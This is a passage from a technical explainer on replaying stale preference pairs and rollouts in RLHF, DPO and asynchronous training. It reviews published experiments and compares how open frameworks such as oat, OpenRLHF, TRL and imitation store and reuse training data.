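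Normalising the scores to a fixed mean and standard deviation removes any shift common to all prompts and any change in overall scale. If one prompt's scores rise by 1 and another's fall by 1, the batch mean stays the same and both shifts remain. GRPO normalises within each prompt's group, which removes both shifts and any change in scale. But it gives scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it can turn trivial differences into strong training signals. With either kind of normalisation, an untrained reward model also pushes the policy as hard as a well-trained one.

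A system can update the reward model less often. Stored scores then stay valid for longer, and a value network has time to adjust. But the policy also has longer to exploit the current reward model's mistakes.

### What early control experiments found

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games while the reward model was changing. They chose policy-gradient algorithms, which train on recent experience, partly because these methods work better when the reward changes. On the robot tasks they also adjusted the entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, because a policy that has settled on one behaviour may explore too little when the reward changes.

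They averaged the outputs of an ensemble of three reward networks, normalising each network's output first so that none dominated merely because its scores were larger. They then scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The paper notes that changing the learning rate and the exploration bonus would have had the same effect as the smaller Atari scale. This is the same trade-off as between reward scale and $\beta$, with the exploration bonus in place of the KL penalty.

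For Atari, the preference buffer kept only the latest 3,000 labels, and the team trained the reward model on them in a continuous loop. The cap was meant to give new labels enough weight once the total became large, since new labels might reflect a shift in the agent's behaviour. In a run with 5,500 labels, the buffer had dropped the oldest 2,500 by the end. The remaining labels could still be old, because labelling slowed as training went on. On the published schedule, the oldest label in the final buffer would date from roughly 8 million steps into a run of 50 million steps.

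The reward model typically processed one label for every ten steps of the agent, so it used each label about 900 times on average. To control overfitting, the team held out $1/e$ of the labels (about 37%) for each network and adjusted a penalty on its weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. None of the paper's ablations varied the cap, so its contribution is unknown.

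Limiting updates makes the reward more stable, but updates can be limited too much. The endless Pong volleys came from an ablation that collected all the labels at the start, using 700 synthetic labels for the robots and 5,000 for Atari. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent reached situations the labels didn't cover, so the reward model captured only part of the true goal.

Four years later, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made it practical to reuse old experience under a changing reward. Their agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains repeatedly on stored experience. That experience carries rewards from earlier versions of the reward model, which can destabilise learning. PEBBLE handles this in a fixed order:

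1. A judge labels a set of new pairs, which join a preference buffer that keeps everything.
2. The reward model trains on random batches from that buffer.
3. The new reward model re-scores every stored step of the agent's experience.
4. The agent trains on the re-scored experience until the next labelling session.

The preference labels stay as they were, while the rewards change.

An ablation isolated the effect of the third step, re-scoring, on a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, with 1,400 labels and ten runs per version. Re-scoring improved performance significantly. Performance improved further when the agent explored on its own before labelling began, because the judge then saw more varied behaviour.

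Lee and colleagues also compared PEBBLE as a whole with their own PPO version of the 2017 method. On three movement tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward, while the 2017 method didn't match PPO trained on the true reward even with more labels. The ablation is better evidence about re-scoring, because the two systems also differ in their learning algorithm and in how they choose pairs.

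Stale scores may be less damaging for language models than for SAC agents. SAC trains a network to predict future reward partly from its own earlier predictions, so an error in one reward can spread to many predictions. Many RLHF systems give each response a single score, and with a group baseline an error stays within one group of responses. This makes re-scoring less urgent, but also simple.

### Why an old pair can suit the reward model but not the policy

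Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids stored scores because it has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is a constant for each prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses. Training can then minimise

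$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the margin. As in a reward model, a pair has more influence if the margin is small or negative. The DPO gradient raises the policy's own probability of writing $y^+$ relative to $y^-$, whereas a reward model's gradient adjusts two scores.

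An old pair can therefore be useful for training a reward model but nearly useless for training a policy with DPO. In the length example, early pairs were the only evidence that very short responses are bad, and the reward model needs that evidence in case the policy starts writing short responses again. With DPO, suppose the current policy gives both old responses a probability of $e^{-200}$. Raising the preferred one to $e^{-190}$ lowers the loss but makes no practical difference to how often the policy writes it. The update also changes shared weights, so it affects responses that no judge compared.

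Even for likely responses, the loss constrains only how their probabilities change relative to each other. If the probability of $y^+$ falls from 1% to 0.5% and that of $y^-$ falls from 1% to 0.1%, the loss decreases, although both responses are less likely and 1.4% of the probability has moved to other text. If the pair is old, that text may be further from anything the judges have seen.

Reuse also affects the policy more directly in DPO than in RLHF with a reward model, because an inflated margin in DPO is already a change in the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 means that the odds of $y^+$ over $y^-$ are $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times what they were under the reference policy. In RLHF, an inflated margin first changes a score, which an engineer can rescale before it reaches the policy.

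Pairs can still be useful when another model wrote them. In the original DPO experiments on summarisation, the pairs came from a different but similarly trained model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 57% for PPO. For dialogue, the pairs came from an unknown model, so the team first fine-tuned its own model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. Stored pairs seem to be useful when the policy could plausibly write the responses in them.

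### Separate data for each model in Llama 3

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. If the batches were equal in size, the reward model's pairs in the sixth round would have had a mean age of 2.5 rounds.

The paper explains that DPO used recent pairs because they are closer to what the policy currently writes. The pairs weren't strictly the policy's own, because annotators compared responses from two different models for each prompt. Both kinds of training dropped pairs in which the preferred response was only slightly or marginally better. SEA similarly separates the data for its two learners.

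Llama 3's training also added a second term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the policy for giving the preferred response a high probability. One aim was to stop that probability from falling.

Drift in the reward model's scores matters less in this design than in PPO. The team mainly used the model to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores or changing their scale doesn't affect that choice. The team also treated data in the top quarter of reward scores as high quality. This filter compares responses across prompts, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores could change which data it keeps.

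Meta's team was experienced and worked at large scale, but we can't tell from its decision how much old pairs would have hurt DPO.

### How much staleness the policy tolerates

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of stale responses on policy training. The policy generated $N$ batches of 512 responses, then trained on them one at a time before generating more. With $N = 1$, every response came from the current policy. With $N = 64$, the last batch was 63 updates old when the policy trained on it. Each run had 256 updates and used about 131,000 responses.

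The task was summarising Reddit posts, and the policy in the main tests had 410 million parameters. A gold model with 6.7 billion parameters labelled the reward model's training pairs and evaluated the finished summaries. The reward model stayed fixed throughout, so its scores never went out of date and the experiment isolates the effect of the responses' age.

With PPO, the win rate was similar for $N = 1$ and $N = 2$, then fell as $N$ grew. But at any given KL divergence from the starting model, the win rate was about the same for every $N$. Staleness seemed to slow the policy's progress without making it learn something worse.

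The choice of algorithm made a large difference. PPO did best with fresh data but lost much of its advantage as the data aged, and RLOO, a simpler algorithm, also got worse. Online DPO, in which the reward model labels pairs of the policy's recent responses, lost the least performance as data aged and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. To check whether having two responses per prompt explained this, the team fine-tuned a policy on the better of two responses. That method also lost performance with stale data, which suggests that Online DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a preferred response with a rejected one.

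This complicates the argument against old pairs in DPO but doesn't refute it. The pairs were at most 63 updates old, and the same policy had generated them earlier in the run. Pairs from several rounds back could differ far more from the current policy's outputs.

Larger policies were more robust to stale responses. At 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO came close to the best result even with $N = 64$. Larger reward models reduced over-optimisation but didn't make the policy more robust to stale responses.

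The team then trained with responses one update old, generating new text on one processor while others trained the policy. This matched synchronous training and took about 25% less time at 2.8 billion parameters. A chatbot with 8 billion parameters trained about 40% faster with equal quality, as judged by GPT-4. Reusing each batch for two or three updates also raised the win rate for a given number of responses at the two smaller model sizes, but the team concludes that such attempts to use spare computing time reduced performance.

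### A replay buffer inside preference optimisation

*Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result for replay. Its method, SAPO, trains the policy on stored pairs without a reward model or judge. The preferred response always comes from a fixed dataset of about 7,600 dialogues. To make the rejected response, the system cuts a 256-token segment out of the preferred one, has a model write a replacement, and keeps the rest. The label is correct only if the original segment is better, which won't always be true.

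The model that generates the segments is a running average of the policy's weights, so it changes more smoothly than the policy. The new pairs enter a first-in, first-out queue of 2,000. The probability of drawing a pair for training is inversely proportional to the number of times it has already been drawn, which evens out reuse without a strict limit. The queue holds about a quarter of an epoch's data, so its pairs are fairly recent even though training lasts four epochs.

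Yin and colleagues compared this with training on pairs from the current policy. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which is related to DPO but needs no reference model.

| Benchmark | Current policy's pairs | Averaged model and queue |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (knowledge and reasoning) | 65.97 | 67.36 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.73 | 50.39 |
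| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.49 | 7.45 |

The gain on instruction-following is large, but the difference in conversation is negligible. Yin and colleagues attribute the gains to more stable training data. But the comparison replaces both the queue and the averaged model, so either could be responsible. It also tests staleness only in the rejected responses, because the preferred responses never change. Each rejected response, unless it is short, shares most of its text with a preferred one. The result supports a short queue for this kind of pair, but it provides little evidence about a long history of pairs in which an old policy wrote both responses.

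### Newer work on stale rollouts

Since 2024, the pressure to train on older responses has grown because generating responses takes so much of the training time. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* identifies stability and a useful learning signal as the main challenges. It adds that updating the weights on the generating machines less often would make it easier to spread one training run across several data centres, but the responses used for training would also be older.

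Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, find that stale responses produce a few extreme importance weights, and that those responses then dominate the update. A fall in the effective sample size predicts the problem reliably. The usual formula for weights $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 99 responses in a batch have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the batch is equivalent to only about four equally weighted responses. Their method lowers the learning rate when this effective sample size falls. It also chooses a baseline that minimises variance. They report stable training with responses up to 128 steps old.

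*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) treats reuse as an advantage. Its method trains on earlier responses and matches or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and coding with fewer samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) instead overlaps generation with training while using only the current policy's responses. It reports much higher throughput with comparable results, so faster training doesn't always require stale data.

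The experiments in *Stable Asynchrony* and *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* mostly concern mathematics, code and tool use, where a program can often check the answer. A correct solution stays correct however long it sits in the rollout buffer. When the reward model updates every round, however, a stored response's score becomes outdated along with the response itself. A delay that is safe in those experiments may therefore be too long for online RLHF unless the system re-scores stored responses.

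## What open RLHF frameworks store and reuse

Most people who train a model with RLHF start from an open-source framework that already contains the training loop, and that choice determines which replay experiments are easy to run. Liu and colleagues argue that many earlier studies of online training stopped after a few rounds because no fast open system existed, even though the theory behind those studies usually assumes many rounds.

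The buffer in most of these packages is a rollout buffer. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open reinforcement learning libraries, explains why the libraries have similar designs. Generating one batch of 32,000-token responses from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, while the training processors sit idle. The libraries therefore generate and train on separate groups of processors, with a rollout buffer between them. This keeps the hardware busy but doesn't help a reward model learn more from each human label.

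To replay preference pairs, a framework also needs a store of labelled pairs, a reward-model trainer that runs while the policy trains, and a way to pass the updated reward model to the process that scores responses.

### How oat divides the work

Oat, the framework that Liu's team built for SEA, has all of these parts. The team released it in October 2024, and the package page for version 0.2.4 of Oat lists updates up to October 2025. Three kinds of process share the work:

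- Actors generate responses, using a package for fast text generation called vLLM.
- An oracle labels the responses. It can be a small reward model running inside the actor's process, a larger one on a separate server, a language model reached through OpenAI's API, or a set of rules that check an answer.
- A learner updates the policy and sends the new weights to every actor after each gradient step.

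Oat can use two reward models at once. One acts as the oracle, standing in for the human judge, and stays fixed throughout training. The other is SEA's ensemble of heads, which is trained on the oracle's labels.

Most of oat's algorithms don't train a separate reward model. In online DPO, the policy learns directly from the labelled pairs. Of oat's three exploration algorithms, only SEA trains a reward model. The other two, APL and XPO, also build on DPO and use the policy's own probabilities instead.

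Oat's release notes suggest that development has moved away from preference learning. The updates listed since launch cover mathematical reasoning with automatically checked answers, a corrected version of GRPO, training with LoRA adapters, and numerical precision. None of this work needs a preference buffer, because a program that checks answers doesn't have to learn from labels. Before using oat to study reward-model replay, it is worth checking that the SEA example still runs on the installed version.

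### Where oat's processes run

Liu's team tested two layouts on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). In the first, the actors, learner and oracle share every GPU. This uses the hardware fully but needs so much memory that they used it only for 1-billion-parameter models. In the second, the actors and oracle use four GPUs and the learner uses the other four, so each group spends part of its time waiting for the other.

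Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the actors start the next batch before the learner finishes, so that the policy trains on responses one update old. This delay would matter more for the policy, which currently trains on completely fresh pairs, than for SEA's reward model, which already trains on pairs dozens or hundreds of rounds old. The heads would also choose pairs using slightly older predictions.

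The team timed online DPO in oat against the version in TRL, a training library from Hugging Face. Oat took as little as two-fifths of TRL's time per batch of 128, with the largest gain at 2.8 billion parameters. TRL ran every stage in one process, so it spent very little time moving weights, but it generated text much more slowly. Both packages have changed since 2024. The benchmark used a fixed reward model as the judge and didn't train a second one, so it doesn't show how much time replay would add.

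Replay probably takes up a small part of the total time. If SEA's frozen transformer outputs 1,024 numbers for each response, its twenty heads have about 3 million weights in total. That is 0.3% of the size of the smallest policy, so training the heads and sending them to the actors should take little time.

### Oat's two stores

Oat stores the policy's training data separately from the reward model's. The documented commands set the policy buffer's length to the rollout batch size, so each new batch replaces the previous one. With DPO, this buffer still serves as a rollout buffer, even though it holds labelled pairs as a preference buffer would.

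Lengthening the policy buffer would therefore not test reward-model replay. A four-batch buffer would have the policy train on pairs up to three rounds old but leave the reward model's data unchanged. Any change in the win rate would show how well DPO works with old pairs.

The reward model has its own store, which takes in every pair the judge labels. The published method doesn't mention a capacity limit, and the experiments couldn't have shown the effect of a limit of 50,000 pairs or more, because no run used more than 50,000 labels. A longer run might reach a limit set in the code, and the oldest pairs could then disappear without any obvious sign. It is worth checking the limit, and which pairs the code removes, before collecting more than 50,000 labels.

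The paper's pseudocode and text also describe the reward-model update differently. The pseudocode takes one gradient step on the entire history, while the text describes steps on $m = 5$ randomly drawn batches. In the last round of the idealised 390-round run, the pseudocode would process 49,920 pairs to take one step, while the procedure in the text would process 640 pairs to take five. Anyone reimplementing SEA should follow the text. The pseudocode also handles one prompt at a time for simplicity, whereas the experiments used batches of 128.

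Because the transformer is frozen, its output for a given response doesn't change, so a system like SEA could store that output alongside the text. At 1,024 numbers per response and four bytes per number, 50,000 pairs would take about 410 megabytes. Training on an old pair would then involve only the heads. The text is still worth keeping because the stored numbers become useless if someone switches to a different transformer.

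### What a checkpoint needs to contain

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run that lets it continue after an interruption. Losing a rollout buffer does little harm because the current policy can generate new responses, but a lost preference buffer may contain labels that someone paid for.

Losing the buffer also changes how the reward model trains after the restart. If the idealised run stops after round 200 and resumes with the right weights but an empty preference buffer, it loses the 25,600 pairs collected so far. In round 201 the system still draws five batches, but the buffer holds only the 128 newest pairs, so each one is used about five times in that round. By round 390, a pair from round 201 has been used 29 times on average, compared with 3.3 times if the buffer had been kept.

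| After the restart | Buffer saved | Buffer lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs available in round 201 | 25,728 | 128 |
| Uses of a new pair in round 201 | 0.025 | 5 |
| Uses of that pair by round 390 | 3.3 | 29 |

The reward model would therefore lose accuracy on older responses and overfit to new ones. The weights would load correctly, so the cause could be hard to find.

A checkpoint for an ensemble like SEA's should also include each head's initial weights and the number of samples so far. The penalty that keeps the heads different measures each head's distance from its initial weights. If the code treats the reloaded weights as the initial ones, the penalty will pull the heads towards where they were when the run stopped. The sample count matters because SEA sends all of its first 1,000 samples to the judge, and if the count resets, it will send all of the next 1,000 too.

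Oat evaluates the policy during training, so users don't have to save and reload a model just to measure its win rate. A long run still needs checkpoints in case it fails.

The safest arrangement is to write every label to a permanent file outside the checkpoint folder. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* includes settings that limit the number of checkpoints and the storage they use. These limits are sensible for model weights, but if the only copy of the labels were in the checkpoint folders, deleting an old checkpoint could delete labels too.

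A separate file also helps when the policy collapses and an engineer goes back to an earlier checkpoint. The labels collected after that checkpoint are still correct, and they may be especially useful because they cover the responses the policy produced as it went wrong. But the new run won't repeat the version of the policy that produced those responses, so the round number alone no longer identifies where a pair came from. The file should also record the policy version.

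### OpenRLHF

OpenRLHF is a widely used framework for training language models on many processors at once. Its training guide lists supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and reinforcement learning as three parts. The documentation treats reward-model training as a separate job from policy training, with its own command, and the example trains the reward model for one epoch. Policy training then uses a separate buffer of rollouts.

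OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes two ways to supply rewards to the policy trainer. The user can start a server with an already trained reward model, which scores the text the trainer sends it. The guide's example uses a model with 8 billion parameters. Alternatively, the user can write a short Python function that returns a score for each prompt and response.

Either route could support a reward model that changes between rounds, although the engineer would have to build the loop:

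1. Save some of the policy's responses in pairs, and send them to the judge.
2. Add the labelled pairs to a permanent file.
3. Run the reward-model command on pairs chosen from that file.
4. Load the new reward model into the scoring server.
5. Continue training the policy.

Because the reward-model command reads an ordinary dataset, the engineer can set the replay rule when writing the file. Including every pair means refitting on the full history. Including only the last ten rounds has the same effect as a first-in, first-out buffer. Listing recent pairs twice doubles their weight, but also their reuse.

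The server should switch models only between batches, so that one reward model scores every response to a prompt. The trainer uses the same address before and after the switch, so the request doesn't show which version produced a score. As a safeguard, the server can return the model's version number with each score, and the custom function can reject any batch scored by more than one version.

OpenRLHF offers an importance sampling correction for PPO, but it applies to rollouts. Someone who wants to reweight old preference pairs would have to add the weights to the reward model's loss.

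NVIDIA's NeMo RL also has a separate entry point for this stage, a script that trains a Bradley-Terry reward model (*Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*).

### TRL and two meanings of "online"

According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, reward models typically learn by supervised training on a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. TRL's reward trainer takes such a dataset as input, so the pairs exist before training starts. An engineer can run the trainer again after each round of labelling, as with OpenRLHF's command.

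The documentation for version 1.9.0 also describes reinforcement learning with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO. Its example trains a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using a function to check whether each answer is correct. Hugging Face call this online learning because the model trains on responses it generates during the run.

"Online" means something different here than in online preference training, where new *labels* also arrive during the run. In the RLOO example, the responses are new but the rule that scores them never changes, so a trainer described as online can use a fixed reward.

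The same confusion can arise with online DPO, which TRL already offered in 2024. Online DPO needs a judge to compare the two responses in each new pair, but the judge can be a fixed reward model. Oat's benchmark ran both packages this way, so the policy was trained on fresh pairs throughout without any reward model being trained on them.

TRL's policy trainers, like OpenRLHF's, accept a scoring function from the user. That function could call a reward model that a separate process keeps updating, but the user would have to supply that process, the preference buffer and the judge.

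### RLHFlow's online recipe

RLHFlow, the project behind *RLHF Workflow* by Dong and colleagues, published scripts for online RLHF and iterative DPO. In a record from later in October 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates their latest change to 7 October.

In each RLHFlow iteration, the policy generates responses, a model trained beforehand picks the better and worse ones in place of a human rater, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. The labelled pairs accumulate across iterations, so RLHFlow keeps a preference buffer, but it uses the buffer to train the policy.

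A fixed judge helps with replay because its standards never change, so labels from the first iteration can't conflict with labels from the third, as they can when annotators receive new instructions. But new pairs add no new human judgements. If the judge wrongly prefers long answers, every iteration adds more labels with the same mistake, and the policy has more chances to learn it.

The effect of the growing collection depends on which pairs each policy update uses and where the policy starts. The table compares three possible schedules for a run with three equal-sized iterations of one epoch each.

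| Schedule | Uses of a pair from iteration 1, 2 and 3 | Mean age of pairs in iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest pairs only, continuing from the last policy | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| All pairs so far, continuing from the last policy | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| All pairs so far, restarting from the initial policy | 1, 1, 1 for the final policy | 1 |

In the second schedule, half of all training uses go to pairs from the first iteration, which least resemble the policy's final responses. The third spreads the uses evenly but repeats earlier training in each iteration. An engineer can tell which schedule a script follows by checking which files it reads in the last iteration and which model it starts from.

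Liu and colleagues argue that this design may also waste labels. It collects pairs in a few large batches, so most pairs in a batch come from a policy that hasn't yet learned from the others. When the judge is a model running on the engineer's own machines, though, extra labels require only computing time.

### Trinity-RFT's general buffer

Trinity-RFT, a framework for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning, makes stored experience central to its design. Its buffer can hold different kinds of training data, and users can filter out unsuitable items and choose which of the rest to train on first.

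These features would also be useful for preference pairs. A filter could remove pairs labelled under outdated instructions, and a priority based on the round number would favour recent pairs. A system can also replay the highest-scoring rollouts, but applying this kind of priority to preference pairs needs more care, because a pair has no score of its own and ranking pairs by loss would favour mislabelled ones.

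Even with a flexible buffer, Trinity-RFT, like any general system, needs each algorithm's configuration to connect the buffer to a reward-model trainer and the trainer to the scorer.

### Stored comparisons in imitation

The imitation library, which is for control tasks such as moving a simulated robot, follows the original method of Christiano and colleagues more closely than the language-model frameworks do. It cycles through collecting comparisons, training the reward model and training the agent, so the agent's reward changes throughout the run.

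An April 2024 copy of the imitation library's documentation shows how to build the trainer from separate parts. One picks short clips of the agent's behaviour, another gets a preference between two clips, and a third trains the reward network on those preferences. The example trains an agent to balance a simulated pendulum, using synthetic preferences instead of a person's.

Its settings cover much of what a replay experiment needs to vary:

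- the number of rounds;
- the share of comparisons to collect at the start, and the schedule for the rest;
- the number of epochs of reward-model training;
- a multiplier that gives the reward model extra epochs at the beginning.

The trainer can also limit the number of stored comparisons.

When a framework sets the amount of training in epochs, each round takes longer as the buffer grows, because an epoch covers every stored comparison. SEA draws a fixed number of batches per round, so a larger buffer doesn't add training. Suppose a run has 60 equal rounds, and the reward model makes three passes over all its stored comparisons in each round. If the buffer discards nothing, the model trains on first-round comparisons 180 times and on last-round comparisons three times.

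| Limit on stored comparisons | Uses of a first-round comparison | Uses of a last-round comparison | Total training, in rounds' worth of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 3 | 5,490 |
| Latest ten rounds | 30 | 3 | 1,665 |

The limit therefore controls sample age, reuse and computing time together. If the agent did better with the smaller buffer, the cause could be fresher data or less overfitting. To separate the two, the number of epochs has to fall as the buffer grows. A ten-round buffer with four epochs and a twenty-round buffer with two both use each comparison about 40 times, except for comparisons collected near the end of the run.

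With three epochs per round and a first-round multiplier of 4, the reward model makes 12 passes over the first few comparisons before it trains on any others. An untrained network needs some initial training to give the agent a useful reward. But heavy early training caused lasting damage in the primacy bias experiments, so the multiplier is one of the first settings to test.

Control tasks take much less compute to run than language models, so the imitation library is a good place to try a replay rule before testing it at scale. The results won't transfer exactly, because the library's reward networks usually start from random weights instead of a pretrained language model.

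### The frameworks compared

| Framework | When the reward model learns | What the main store holds | Sampling and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| oat 0.2.4 (2025), running SEA | Every round, alongside the policy | All judge-labelled pairs, with a separate one-batch store for the policy | Five random batches per round, as Liu and colleagues describe it |
| OpenRLHF | Before policy training, in the documented workflow | Policy rollouts | One epoch over a fixed set of pairs in the reward-model example |
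| TRL 1.9.0 | In a separate trainer, from a dataset of pairs | New responses and their scores, in the RLOO example | The user chooses the pairs for each reward-model run |
| RLHFlow's recipe (2024) | Before the first iteration | Pairs labelled by a fixed preference model | The policy trains on the pairs with DPO |
| Trinity-RFT | When a configuration includes a reward-model trainer | General experience | Filters and priorities |
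| imitation (2024 documentation) | Every round, between periods of agent training | Compared clips, up to an optional limit | A set number of epochs per round |

A "replay buffer" in an RLHF package usually holds rollouts, and in the standard workflow, reward model training usually finishes before policy training starts. Of the frameworks in the table, oat is the most direct starting point for replaying preference pairs with a language model, and imitation is the easiest for small experiments. With OpenRLHF or TRL, periodic training is the simplest option.

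Two quick checks show what a particular installation does. The first is to print one entry from the buffer and see whether it holds a labelled pair or a single scored response. The second matters more, because in a package that uses DPO the policy's buffer can also contain pairs. It is to score the same 100 responses with the reward model before and after one round of training. If all the scores are identical, the reward model isn't learning from the new labels.
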